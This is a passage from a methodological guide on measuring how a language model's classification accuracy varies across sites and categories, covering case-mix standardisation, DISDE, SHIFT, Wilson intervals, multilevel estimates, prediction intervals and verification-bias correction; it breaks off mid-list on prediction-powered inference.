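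### The choice of standard

In this example, the choice of which site's case mix to use as the standard makes no difference, because the shares differ only for stroke and pneumonia, and GPT-5's accuracy happens to be 17 points lower in Dar es Salaam for both. The choice would matter if cirrhosis replaced pneumonia, since GPT-5 identified 87% of cirrhosis cases in Bohol and 30% in Dar es Salaam. The total gap would then be 34.3 points, and how it split between case mix and performance would depend on the standard.

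| Standard | Within-category part | Mix part |
|---|---|---|
| Bohol's case mix | 23.8 points | 10.5 points |
| Dar es Salaam's case mix | 35.8 points | −1.5 points |
| Average of the two | 29.8 points | 4.5 points |

With Dar es Salaam's case mix as the standard, the within-category part is larger than the whole gap. GPT-5 is 57 points worse on cirrhosis in Dar es Salaam than in Bohol, and cirrhosis makes up half of the imaginary deaths in Dar es Salaam but a fifth of those in Bohol. The mix part is slightly negative because GPT-5 is better at cirrhosis than at stroke in Bohol. If it had performed as it did in Bohol, Dar es Salaam's mix would have been a little easier for it.

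Both rows are correct, but they answer different questions. A health official in Dar es Salaam who wants to know how much accuracy could improve by fixing whatever makes GPT-5 perform worse there needs the local case mix. With that mix, accuracy would rise from 52.3% to 88.1% if GPT-5 did as well on each cause as it does in Bohol. An average of the two rows would describe a case mix that neither site has. It is best to choose a case mix before seeing the results, and to report the results for the other one too.

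A comparison of more than two sites needs one standard case mix for all of them. GPT-5's range of 30% to 64% across the six verbal autopsy sites came from such a comparison. Each of ten causes had the same weight at every site, so differences in how common those causes were can't explain the range.

Standardisation has two limits, even with plenty of data. It works only for measures that are averages over records, such as accuracy, and not directly for macro-F1 or positive predictive value. It also requires an accuracy figure for every category at every site. Pemba had no stroke deaths in the data, so the data can't show how accurate GPT-5 would be there with Dar es Salaam's case mix.

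### From categories to any feature

A gap between sites within one category may still reflect different kinds of records rather than worse performance on the same kind. Families' accounts were far longer in Bohol than in Dar es Salaam, so GPT-5 may have received very different texts for two deaths from stroke. Splitting each cause into detailed and brief records would make the comparison fairer.

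The same arithmetic works for any features of the records, such as category, length, age of the patient or specialty of the author. For two sites A and B, it is usual to write it in terms of errors:

error rate at B − error rate at A = covariate part + outcome part

covariate part = (error rate that A's results would give with B's mix of features) − (error rate at A)

outcome part = average, over B's records, of (B's error rate − A's error rate for records with the same features)

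The covariate part measures how much harder B's records are, judged by the model's results at A. The outcome part measures how much more often the model is wrong at B than at A on records with the same features. If the only feature is the true category, these are the mix part and the within-category part, with B's case mix as the standard. Feng and colleagues note that economists have long used a similar method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to explain differences in income between groups.

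The result depends on which features the analyst includes. A language model given the same text and prompt should give the same answer at every site, apart from random variation. If the features captured the whole text, a large outcome part could therefore only mean that the sites label the same text differently, which is concept shift. If the analyst uses only a few coarse features, the outcome part also includes the effect of everything those features leave out. The possible reasons Feng and colleagues give for a large outcome part include differences in measurement error, differences in how the outcome is defined, and missing variables that would have helped predict the outcome.

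Cai and colleagues deliberately withheld people's education from the employment model they moved from West Virginia to Maryland. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so people who looked alike to the model had different chances of having a job in the two states, and the analysis attributed much of the drop in accuracy to the outcome part. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. The equivalent for a zero-shot classifier would be to add a missing field to the record, which takes much less work than labelling thousands of local records.

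### DISDE: comparing sites on the records they share

When records have many features, some kinds of record will occur at only one site, as stroke deaths do in the comparison of Dar es Salaam with Pemba. No method can show whether the model would do better or worse on such records at the site that lacks them. Cai and colleagues therefore developed DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), which compares the sites on a shared population. In this population, a kind of record is common only if it is common at both sites.

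DISDE needs labelled records from both sites, the model's answers and a set of features. The analyst first trains a simple classifier to predict each record's site from the features. Records that this classifier can't place confidently are the kind found at both sites. The analyst then weights each record by the estimated probability that it came from the other site, with a correction if the sites have unequal numbers of records. Finally, the analyst calculates the model's error rate at each site twice, once without the weights and once with them.

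The cirrhosis example shows the effect of the weights when cause of death is the only feature. Strokes make up 50% of deaths in Bohol and 20% in Dar es Salaam, so a stroke death has a 71% chance (50 / 70) of being from Bohol. Each stroke death from Bohol gets a weight of 0.29, and each one from Dar es Salaam gets a weight of 0.71. Applying the same calculation to the other causes gives a shared population of about 33% strokes, 33% cirrhosis deaths and 34% road traffic deaths.

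| | Overall accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bohol, own case mix | 86.6% | |
| Bohol, shared case mix | 87.8% | +1.2 |
| Dar es Salaam, shared case mix | 59.0% | −28.7 |
| Dar es Salaam, own case mix | 52.3% | −6.7 |

The drop of 28.7 points is the outcome part, measured on the kinds of records found at both sites. The other two changes are due to case mix. Here DISDE only adds another standard case mix, between those of the two sites. It is more useful when one site lacks a kind of record. DISDE gives such records zero weight, so they can't distort the comparison, and any effect they have shows up in the first or last change.

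Cai and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each change. If accuracy drops between the original site and the shared population, developers may only need to give more weight in training to the records that were already hard to classify. A drop within the shared population may require new labels or additional features. If accuracy drops between the shared population and the new site, the model does badly on records that were rare or absent before, and developers need to collect more of them.

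They tested this advice on census data. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under classified 66% of the general population correctly. DISDE attributed most of the drop to people unlike those in the training data, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When younger people were only overrepresented in the training data, DISDE attributed more of the drop to hard cases already present, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

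These remedies assume that the user can retrain the model. With a zero-shot classifier, the closest equivalent to reweighting would be to revise the prompt while looking mainly at the hard records. Kinds of records that were absent at the original site may need a new category or instruction.

With hospital notes, a classifier could probably identify the hospital from a letterhead or a standard phrase, so almost no record would count as shared, even if the patients were identical. The features should describe what makes a case easy or hard, such as the symptoms mentioned, and leave out signs of where the note came from that don't affect the answer. Cai and colleagues also warn against reading too much into how the mix effect divides between the first and last changes, because that division is partly arbitrary.

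### SHIFT: looking for subgroups with a large drop

DISDE explains the average gap, but a small average gap can hide a large one in a subgroup. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another. A two-point drop may not matter clinically, but it could come from a much larger drop among a few patients. The paper's method, SHIFT, tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has an unacceptable drop in performance, then looks for variables that could explain it.

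The analyst provides labelled records from both sites, with the model's answers and the features, and decides in advance on the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop that matter. In a study of readmission, for instance, Singh and colleagues chose 5% of records and 2 percentage points. SHIFT then proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the records from each site into two halves. On one half, it trains models to estimate how often errors occur at each site for records with given features, and how common such records are at one site relative to the other.
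2. Using these estimates, it picks out the subgroup that seems to suffer most from the covariate part, and likewise the one that suffers most from the outcome part.
3. On the other half, it tests whether the drop in each subgroup exceeds the chosen limit. Using fresh records matters because the worst subgroup in any dataset looks bad partly by chance.
4. If a drop does exceed the limit, SHIFT tests whether a change in one variable, or a small group of variables, is enough to explain it.

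In its last step, SHIFT flags any variable that the data do not rule out as an explanation, so with few records it may flag variables that have nothing to do with the drop in performance. Singh and colleagues intend the flagged variables as a list for an expert to investigate.

In their readmission study, a model trained at an academic hospital was 6.1 points less accurate at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. SHIFT found a subgroup, 42% of the patients at the second hospital, in which the covariate part lowered accuracy by 15.4 points. The variable it flagged most strongly, for both the covariate and the outcome part, was the number of emergency department visits, which the two hospitals' data teams had extracted differently. After the researchers corrected this, the covariate part no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. The apparent difference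 between patients was at least partly a difference in data processing, so retraining would not have been the right remedy.

In a second study, a model that predicted public health insurance coverage was 13.7 points less accurate in Louisiana than in Nebraska. The researchers compared retraining the model for everyone with correcting it only for the subgroup and variables that SHIFT had identified. The AUROC in Louisiana rose from 0.69 to 0.73 with full retraining and to 0.75 with the targeted correction, but the difference between the two results could be due to chance. Full retraining also seemed to make predictions worse for some people for whom the original model had worked well. A new prompt can also make some predictions worse, so anyone who rewrites one to fix a subgroup should also check the records that the model was already classifying correctly.

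SHIFT assumes that the records are independent of each other, so a dataset with twenty notes about the same patient would violate this assumption. Its covariate tests also require every kind of record at the new site to occur at the original one, although the analyst can ensure this by dropping the kinds that don't, as in DISDE. The models that estimate error rates and record frequencies must also be reasonably accurate. Singh and colleagues set out the method for yes/no outcomes, so an analyst with a list of 34 causes of death might have to test one cause at a time.

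SHIFT also needs many labeled records. It detected some problems in simulated datasets of only 500 records, but Singh and colleagues recommend that the smallest subgroup of interest contain at least 100. If that subgroup is 5% of the records, the dataset needs 2,000. Pemba, for comparison, had 297 adult deaths in total. Even with enough records, SHIFT can miss a problem, so a negative result is weak evidence that every subgroup is safe. In one simulation, the change affected 8% of records and lowered overall accuracy by about half a point. SHIFT detected it in 56% of the simulated datasets, compared with 26% and 6% for two general tests of whether data have changed.

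For text, the features can be the numbers in an embedding. Singh and colleagues applied the first three steps to embeddings of online comments and detected drops in accuracy at recognising toxic ones. The fourth step explains a drop in terms of the features, so it requires features that people can understand, such as whether a note mentions alcohol, rather than the numbers in an embedding. Researchers have demonstrated both SHIFT and DISDE mainly on models trained for the task. But neither DISDE nor the first three steps of SHIFT requires access to the model's weights, so an organisation could use them with a commercial language model.

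### Smoking histories at more than 100 sites

*Hazard-aware adaptations bridge the generalization gap in large language models* applied the same distinction to a language model's errors. It compared notes from over 100 sites of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) with MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital. The model extracted patients' smoking history in five tasks of varying difficulty. Smoking history helps determine who is eligible for lung cancer screening. Of the veterans who later developed lung cancer, the system identified 59% as eligible, compared with 8% for the VA's existing tools. These figures measure only sensitivity, so they don't show how many veterans the system wrongly identified as eligible.

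The researchers adapted their initial zero-shot prompt to address the errors they saw, and the adapted prompt carried over better from one institution to the other. Its macro-F1 was 0.86 on the VA notes and 0.85 on MIMIC-III, so the model would have appeared to work equally well on both from the overall scores alone.

To see whether it did, the researchers examined 2,955 notes with the model's answers and classified the errors by "hazard", a feature of the text or task that can cause the model to make errors. When a type of error was more frequent at one institution, they asked whether the hazard was more common there or the model made errors on a larger share of the notes containing it. This is standardisation again, since the number of errors equals the number of notes with the hazard times the error rate among those notes. The figures below are invented to show the two patterns.

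| | Notes with the hazard | Error rate in these notes | Errors per 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common hazard: site A | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| More common hazard: site B | 30% | 10% | 30 |
| Worse handling: site A | 20% | 5% | 10 |
| Worse handling: site B | 20% | 15% | 30 |

Site B has three times as many errors as site A in both cases, and only the two middle columns distinguish them.

The study found both patterns. The VA notes contained more templated text, such as standard forms and checklists, and the model made more template-related errors on them. Removing or reformatting the templates before the model reads the notes is a plausible remedy and should help wherever they occur.

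The other pattern appeared when the task's rules conflicted with the model's habits from its original training. For example, a task might count someone who gave up smoking last week as a current smoker, while the model tends to answer "former smoker". Such conflicts were about equally common at both institutions but led to more errors at the "untrained" one, presumably the one whose notes the researchers had not used to adapt the prompt. The adapted prompt had apparently corrected the model's habit only for phrasings the researchers had seen. Removing difficult text would not solve this problem. The prompt needs to state the rule more generally, and someone then has to check it on labelled notes from the other institution.

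Both differences were statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons, and neither was visible in the macro-F1 scores. But the study treats the VA as a single institution, so the 0.86 could combine sites that use templates heavily with sites that hardly use them.

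## Reading a table of results by site and category

Each figure in a breakdown is an estimate from a limited number of records. GPT-5 identified 65% of maternal deaths in Pemba and 94% in Uttar Pradesh. The model may really do worse in Pemba, or the Pemba sample may happen to contain more hard cases. Chance has a larger effect when an analyst divides the data more finely. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women in it, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic.

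### How uncertain a single cell is

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true accuracy in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed accuracy and n is the number of records. If a model labels 9 of 10 records correctly, the formula gives a range of 71% to 109%, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%. If the model labels all 10 correctly, the formula gives exactly 100%, as if there were no uncertainty.

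The textbook interval is also too narrow in less extreme cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests of language models and found that the supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 records. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

(np + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z × √(np(1 − p) + z²/4) / (n + z²)

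For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The centre of the interval is close to the accuracy the model would have with two more right answers and two more wrong ones, which keeps the interval sensible when n is small. For 9 right answers out of 10, the centre is (9 + 1.92) / 13.84 = 0.789 and the half-width is 1.96 × √(0.9 + 0.96) / 13.84 = 0.193. The result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 60% to 98%.

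| Right answers | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

The relevant n depends on the measure. For sensitivity it is the number of true cases, so a test on 10,000 notes with only ten cases of a disease still has the interval in the first row. F1 has no such formula because it is not a simple proportion. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) recommends adding one imaginary record to each of the four cells of the table of right and wrong answers, then resampling the records many times to see how much F1 varies.

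A small sample can still show that two sites differ if the difference is large enough. GPT-5 identified none of the heart attack deaths in Dar es Salaam and 65% of those in Uttar Pradesh. Chen and colleagues don't give the counts, but even with only 20 such deaths at each site, the intervals would be 0% to 16% and 43% to 82%, too far apart for chance to plausibly explain the gap.

Two results can really differ even if their intervals overlap, so comparing two sites requires an interval for the difference itself. If each site had 100 maternal deaths, the interval for GPT-5's 90% in Andhra Pradesh would be 83% to 94%, and the interval for its 79% in Mexico would be 70% to 86%. These overlap, but the interval for the difference between the sites would be about 1 to 21 percentage points, which excludes zero.

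All these intervals assume that the records are independent. If several notes come from the same patient, the model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. Anglin's correction divides n by 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the average number of texts per person and ρ is the share of the variation in correctness that lies between people. The 105 surgical notes in the study of suicidal ideation by Thakkar and colleagues came from only six patients. If ρ were 0.1, a value Anglin uses in simulations, those notes would contain about as much information on accuracy as 40 independent ones. A further correction for having so few patients would reduce this to 23.

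No interval accounts for bias in how records were chosen. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) took conversations in which users had rated a chatbot's responses and sampled rejected responses about twice as often as the rest. The resulting error in the average rating did not shrink as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. In the study of falls after surgery, researchers chose notes differently at the two health systems, so even very narrow intervals would not have made the two scores comparable.

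### Bad cells that are only bad luck

A table with 6 sites and 34 categories has 204 cells. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in every cell, and each cell contained ten records (slightly more than Pemba's average for adults), the chance of five or fewer right answers in a given cell would be 3.3%. About seven cells would therefore show an accuracy of 50% or less, and about 22 would show 100%. A reader who didn't know how the table arose could easily mistake these chance differences for the model's strengths and weaknesses at each site.

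Testing each cell for statistical significance would still produce false alarms. At the usual 5% level, each test has up to a 5% chance of one, so 204 tests would produce up to about ten on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it widens each interval so much that it would hide many real failures in small cells. For 9 right answers out of 10, the Wilson interval would grow from 60–98% to 35–99%.

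It is usually better to choose the few cells that matter most before seeing the results. A health ministry that will use the model to count malaria and maternal deaths at six sites needs to examine only 12 of the 204 cells. If the results in any other cell are poor, it can label more records there before drawing a conclusion.

Another option is to test, for each category, whether accuracy varies between sites more than chance would explain. If GPT-5's true accuracy on maternal deaths were about 84% at all six sites, and each site had 100 such deaths, the six measured accuracies would typically have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is 11 points, so the true accuracy almost certainly differs between sites.

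### Pulling small cells towards the average

*SureMap* (2024) describes two extreme ways to estimate a model's performance in each group. One uses only the group's own records, which is fair to each group but very noisy for small ones. The other gives every group the overall average, which is stable but assumes that there are no differences. A multilevel model takes a weighted average of the two:

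estimate = w × (cell's own accuracy) + (1 − w) × (average accuracy)

w = σ² / (σ² + d)

σ² is the variance of true accuracy between cells, and d is the variance due to chance in a cell's measured accuracy. Suppose the average accuracy is 80% and true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, so σ² is 0.01. In a cell with ten records, d is about 0.8 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.016, so w is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.016), or 0.38. If the model got 4 of the 10 right, the estimate is 0.38 × 40% + 0.62 × 80%, or 65%. With 40 right out of 100, w would be 0.86 and the estimate 46%.

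This approach usually makes the estimates more accurate overall. Kawano and colleagues tested a version of it on a benchmark and on conversations with a deployed AI agent. They had the correct result for every record, so they could compare estimates from small samples with the true values. The multilevel estimates were closer to those values than estimates from each group's own records alone, and their intervals were reliable.

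The method can hide a real failure. If the model is only 40% accurate in the ten-record cell, perhaps because a local category has an unusual definition, the table will still show 65%. In a small cell, the method can't distinguish a low score due to chance from one due to a serious problem, and it assumes that chance is the more likely explanation because most cells are near the average. Kawano and colleagues point out that the method's assumptions matter most in the smallest groups, where an analyst has the least data to check them.

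The choice of average matters too. An analyst can pull the figure for drownings in Uttar Pradesh towards the average for drownings elsewhere, or towards the average for other injuries or all causes in Uttar Pradesh. Using drownings elsewhere would make GPT-5's 15% look better. Using other adult injuries in Uttar Pradesh, on which GPT-5 also did badly, would preserve more of the warning about its poor performance. Kawano and colleagues offer a version that uses such a hierarchy of related categories.

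According to Herlihy and colleagues, analysts tend to leave out very small groups or merge them into an "other" category. Both practices are worse than reporting a multilevel estimate, because readers then can't see a problem in those groups at all. Printing the raw count, such as "4 of 10", next to each multilevel estimate avoids most of the danger. If the raw rate is far below the estimate, the cell needs more labelled records.

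### How much the sites really differ

An organisation that plans to use a model at a new site wants to know how much performance varies from site to site. The results in a table vary more than true performance does, because chance adds to the variation. The standard method for separating true variation from chance comes from meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. The method treats each site's true performance as a draw from a common distribution with mean μ and between-site variance τ², and each observed result as that true performance plus random error.

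The calculation below uses GPT-5's results on maternal deaths as an example. It assumes 100 deaths per site, since Chen and colleagues do not publish the number behind each percentage. It uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because the same calculation with percentages would predict an accuracy of 55% to 113% at a new site, and accuracy cannot exceed 100%. On the log-odds scale, the variance due to chance is about 1 / (np(1 − p)), where n is the number of deaths at a site and p is the accuracy there.

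| Maternal deaths | Share identified | Log-odds | Variance due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh | 90% | 2.20 | 0.111 |
| Bohol | 93% | 2.59 | 0.154 |
| Dar es Salaam | 83% | 1.59 | 0.071 |
| Mexico | 79% | 1.32 | 0.060 |
| Pemba | 65% | 0.62 | 0.044 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 94% | 2.75 | 0.177 |
| Average | 84% | 1.84 | 0.103 |

The six log-odds have a variance of 0.667. Subtracting the average variance due to chance leaves the between-site variance:

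τ² = 0.667 − 0.103 = 0.564

Under these assumptions, about 85% of the variance in the table reflects real differences between sites. The average log-odds of 1.84 corresponds to an accuracy of 86%, slightly above the plain average of 84% because Pemba's low figure has less influence on the log-odds scale.

### The range to expect at a new site

Two different intervals answer two different questions. The confidence interval for the average shows how precisely the data determine GPT-5's performance at a typical site, and here it runs from 73% to 94%. The prediction interval shows where performance at one new site is likely to fall:

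prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE² is the uncertainty in the average, here 0.667 / 6 = 0.111. The multiplier t is 2.57 instead of 1.96 because there are only six sites. The interval on the log-odds scale is therefore 1.84 ± 2.57 × √0.676, or −0.27 to 3.96. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts these limits back to percentages. At a new site, GPT-5 could identify anywhere from 43% to 98% of maternal deaths.

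That range is too wide to help much with planning. A ministry that relied on the overall figure of more than 90% would expect to miss fewer than one in ten maternal deaths, but it could miss more than half.

The exact limits depend on choices that statisticians still debate. The value 2.57 comes from a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of sites. The original version of the formula uses four, two fewer than the number of sites, which makes the lower limit 39%. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls that choice an ad hoc modification, and neither choice is clearly right.

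The assumption of 100 deaths per site matters less. *Bayesian Active Questionnaire Design for Cause-of-Death Assignment Using Verbal Autopsies* (2023) reports 468 maternal deaths in the whole collection, an average of 78 per site. If these deaths were spread across sites in proportion to all adult deaths, Pemba would have only about 18, and the interval would be 45% to 98%.

The interval is wide partly because the sites really differ and partly because six sites are too few to estimate how much. More deaths at the same six sites would not narrow it. With 1,000 deaths per site and the same percentages, the interval would be 40% to 98%, because chance would explain even less of the differences. More sites would narrow it, as the next table shows, assuming the same average and between-site variance throughout.

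| Number of sites tested | Prediction interval for a new site |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12% to over 99% |
| 6 | 43% to 98% |
| 12 | 53% to 97% |
| 30 | 57% to 97% |
| 100 | 59% to 97% |

The interval narrows mostly over the first dozen sites. After that it hardly shrinks, because the remaining width reflects real variation between sites. Narrowing it further requires finding out what distinguishes the sites where the model classifies well from those where it classifies poorly, such as how interviewers record the narrative, and making separate predictions for each kind of site.

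With few sites, the prediction interval is unreliable. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of meta-analyses and checked how much of the true distribution each interval covered. In one scenario with seven studies that differed a lot, most methods covered 80% to 90% of it on average instead of the intended 95%. One method, a parametric bootstrap, averaged close to 95% even with five studies, but that average is misleading because about 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the distribution, while a few covered as little as 20% to 60%. A reader can't tell from a single published interval how much of the distribution it covers.

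A prediction interval also applies only to a new site that resembles those already tested. The six verbal autopsy sites contributed only hospital deaths, so GPT-5's accuracy for women who died at home could be below 43% even if the calculation is correct.

Despite these weaknesses, the interval is much more informative than an average alone. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for medical prediction models, gives an example of good practice in which researchers tested models in 13 regions of the United Kingdom and reported the average, its confidence interval and a prediction interval. None of the multi-site studies of zero-shot classifiers described so far appears to report a prediction interval.

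### What different averages hide

A pooled average counts every record equally, while a per-site average counts every site equally. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on 9,000 records from a large hospital and 60% accurate on 500 records from each of two small ones. The pooled accuracy is 91.5%, which is the expected accuracy on a randomly chosen record. The per-site average is 72%, which is the expected accuracy at a randomly chosen hospital. Neither figure shows that accuracy is only 60% at both small hospitals, so a report also needs the result for the worst site and the number of records behind it.

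Accuracy and macro-F1 present a similar choice. Accuracy depends mostly on the common categories, while rare ones have a large influence on macro-F1 even if their scores are mostly noise. If 10 of 34 categories have fewer than five records each, 29% of the macro-F1 depends on fewer than 50 records. Macro-F1 is also hard to compare between sites when a category is absent from one of them, as stroke is in Pemba. Depending on the software, the absent category is either left out of the average or counted as zero if the model assigns even one death to it.

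Two sites can match on both measures and still have very different problems. For example, a model that sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine might be tested on 1,000 messages at each of two clinics.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 100 | 70 |
| Urgent messages found | 60 | 60 |
| Urgent messages missed | 40 | 10 |
| Routine messages marked urgent | 10 | 40 |
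| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Sensitivity for urgent messages | 60% | 86% |
| Positive predictive value | 86% | 60% |
| Cost, if a missed urgent message is as bad as nine false alarms | 370 | 130 |

The model makes 50 errors at each clinic. Most of those at clinic A leave a sick patient waiting, while most of those at clinic B waste a nurse's time. If one missed case counts as much as nine false alarms, as in the ovarian tumour example, the errors at clinic A do almost three times as much harm. Accuracy and F1 count both types of error equally. A table for a high-stakes use therefore needs sensitivity and positive predictive value for each important category, or an explicit weight for each type of error.

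### Failures inside a category

Even a complete table by site and category can only show differences between the groups that someone chose to separate. The "maternal" category in the verbal autopsy data combines six causes. Among them, Murray and colleagues report 114 deaths from haemorrhage and 113 from disorders involving high blood pressure, but only 18 from obstructed labour. If GPT-5 missed all 18 deaths from obstructed labour and recognised every other maternal death, its accuracy for the category would still be 96%.

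Researchers call such groups hidden subgroups, hidden strata or slices. The groups can be large or small. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), image classifiers averaged 76.3% accuracy, but only 57.3% in their worst group. The researchers identified that group afterwards, using labels they had withheld during the search for weak spots.

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes breaking results down by recorded variables, such as age and sex, as current standard practice. This works only if the failure is related to one of those variables. A breakdown by age would probably have missed how often Llama 3.1 70B mistook drinkers for drug users. Sakib and colleagues discovered this only because they thought to separate notes that mention alcohol.

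Slice discovery algorithms search for such groups automatically. *Domino* (2022) formally defines a slice as a group of records with something in common that an expert would recognise. The model fails on a slice if it performs worse there than on the other records by more than a chosen margin. A typical algorithm looks for clusters of records that have similar embeddings and on which the model makes many errors. A person then reads the records in each cluster and tries to say what they share. For hospital notes, the answer might be "notes copied from another hospital" or "patients who stopped smoking last month".

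These algorithms return a group whether or not the model has a real weakness. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% everywhere and a search examines 100 separate groups of 20 records. There is a 63% chance that at least one group will show an accuracy of 55% or less. A person who reads the errors in that group will probably find a common feature, because any 20 medical notes have something in common. Real searches consider far more than 100 possible groups, so the worst group will look even worse.

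*Where Does My Model Underperform? (2023)* therefore treats each slice as a hypothesis to validate. The analyst first writes a definition that someone else could apply, such as "the note mentions a fall more than a year ago". Someone then applies it to labelled records not used in the search and calculates the model's accuracy on them. If the weakness was due to chance, accuracy on the new records will be about average. SHIFT avoids the same problem by searching one half of the data and testing on the other.

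Confirmation also shows whether the description fits the failure. A search can detect a real problem but define the affected group inaccurately. In two simulations by Singh and colleagues in which the true subgroup was known, SHIFT's search recovered it with only 74% and 42% accuracy. If an analyst defines the group as "notes about older patients" when the real difficulty is long medication lists, the model may do only slightly worse on new records that fit the definition. A small drop is then a reason to reread the errors and try a different definition, which needs to be tested on another set of new records.

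## Estimating accuracy at a new site from a small labelled sample

Based on results from six sites, GPT-5 would be expected to identify between 43% and 98% of maternal deaths at a seventh. Instead of relying on such a range, a hospital or health ministry can measure the model's accuracy by having people label some of its own records. The number of labels it needs depends on whether it wants to know how often the model is right about individual records, or only how common each category is.

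### How many records to label

The simplest design is a random sample of the records that the model will classify. Only the true cases in the sample can be used to estimate sensitivity. Suppose a hospital requires a sensitivity above 85%, and the model finds 90% of the cases in the sample. With 100 cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 83% to 94%, so the true sensitivity could still be below 85%. With 200 cases, the interval runs from 85.1% to 93.4%, which is just above the requirement. If the category makes up 2% of records, finding 200 cases requires labelling about 10,000 records. At two minutes each, that would take one person about eight working weeks.

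Many studies plan their samples with a simpler formula:

cases needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

records needed = cases needed / prevalence

*What is the significance of a new breast mass in women* uses this formula to plan for a sensitivity of 95% with a margin of 5 percentage points. This requires 73 women with cancer, or 365 women in total, because about 20% of the women referred to the centre have cancer. The formula is somewhat optimistic because it relies on the textbook interval. If a test found 69 of 73 cancers, the Wilson interval would be 87% to 98%. The tables in Bujang (2023), *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, are based on a more cautious interval. For a sensitivity of 90% and an interval 10 percentage points wide, they give 395 records at a prevalence of 40%, which means 158 cases. At a prevalence of 2%, 158 cases would require 7,900 records.

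Even 200 cases may not be enough to rule out a sensitivity of 85%. If the model's true sensitivity is exactly 90%, about half of all samples will show a lower figure, and the interval will then include 85%. For an 80% chance of excluding 85%, the hospital needs about 360 cases, which requires about 18,000 records.

### Sampling by the model's own answer

Running the model on all the records first can save much of this work. Suppose it marks 3,800 of 100,000 notes as positive. To measure positive predictive value, the hospital can label 400 of those positives. A random sample would need about 10,500 notes to contain as many.

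If only the model's positives are checked, every true case in the sample is one the model found, so its measured sensitivity will always be 100%. Checking mostly positives is nearly as misleading. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the biopsies are typical of each group, there are about 67 cancers among all the patients with abnormal scans and 50 among all those with normal scans, so the true sensitivity is about 57%.

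This correction amounts to weighting each labelled record by the number of records in its group divided by the number labelled in that group. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* attributes it to Begg and Greenes. It works if the labelled records in each group are a random sample of that group. The table applies the correction to invented counts for the 100,000 notes, with the negatives split by the model's confidence.

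| Model's answer | Records | Labelled | True cases found | Weight | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3,800 | 400 | 190 | 9.5 | 1,805 |
| Negative, low confidence | 5,000 | 1,000 | 36 | 5 | 180 |
| Negative, high confidence | 91,200 | 2,000 | 1 | 45.6 | 46 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,400 | 227 | | 2,031 |

The estimated sensitivity is 1,805 / 2,031, or 89%. Without the weights it would be 190 / 227, or 84%. The 3,400 labels give an estimate about as precise as 8,000 to 9,000 labels from a random sample would. Most of that saving comes from splitting the negatives by confidence, which concentrates the missed cases in a small group. Without that split, the hospital would have to label more than 7,000 negatives for the same precision.

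*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) notes that the ideal groups depend on how much the model's errors vary, which nobody knows before labelling. It instead forms groups from the model's predictions and other features that software can measure. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), dividing the records saves the most labelling when the model is reliable on one large group and unreliable on the rest. The notes in the table fit that description.

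The method's weakness is that a few records can decide the result. If the 2,000 high-confidence negatives had contained no true cases, the estimated sensitivity would have been 91%, and with two it would have been 87%. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test because the researchers found no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. A hospital therefore needs to report how many missed cases its estimate is based on.

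Known cases can also be found in another source, such as incident reports, but they may be unusually easy to recognise, as they may have been in the study of falls after surgery.

### Prediction-powered inference

A ministry that wants to know malaria's share of child deaths could have physicians label a random sample and ignore the model, but a small sample gives an imprecise answer. It could count the model's labels instead, but then the model's errors would bias the total. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources:

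1. The model classifies every record.
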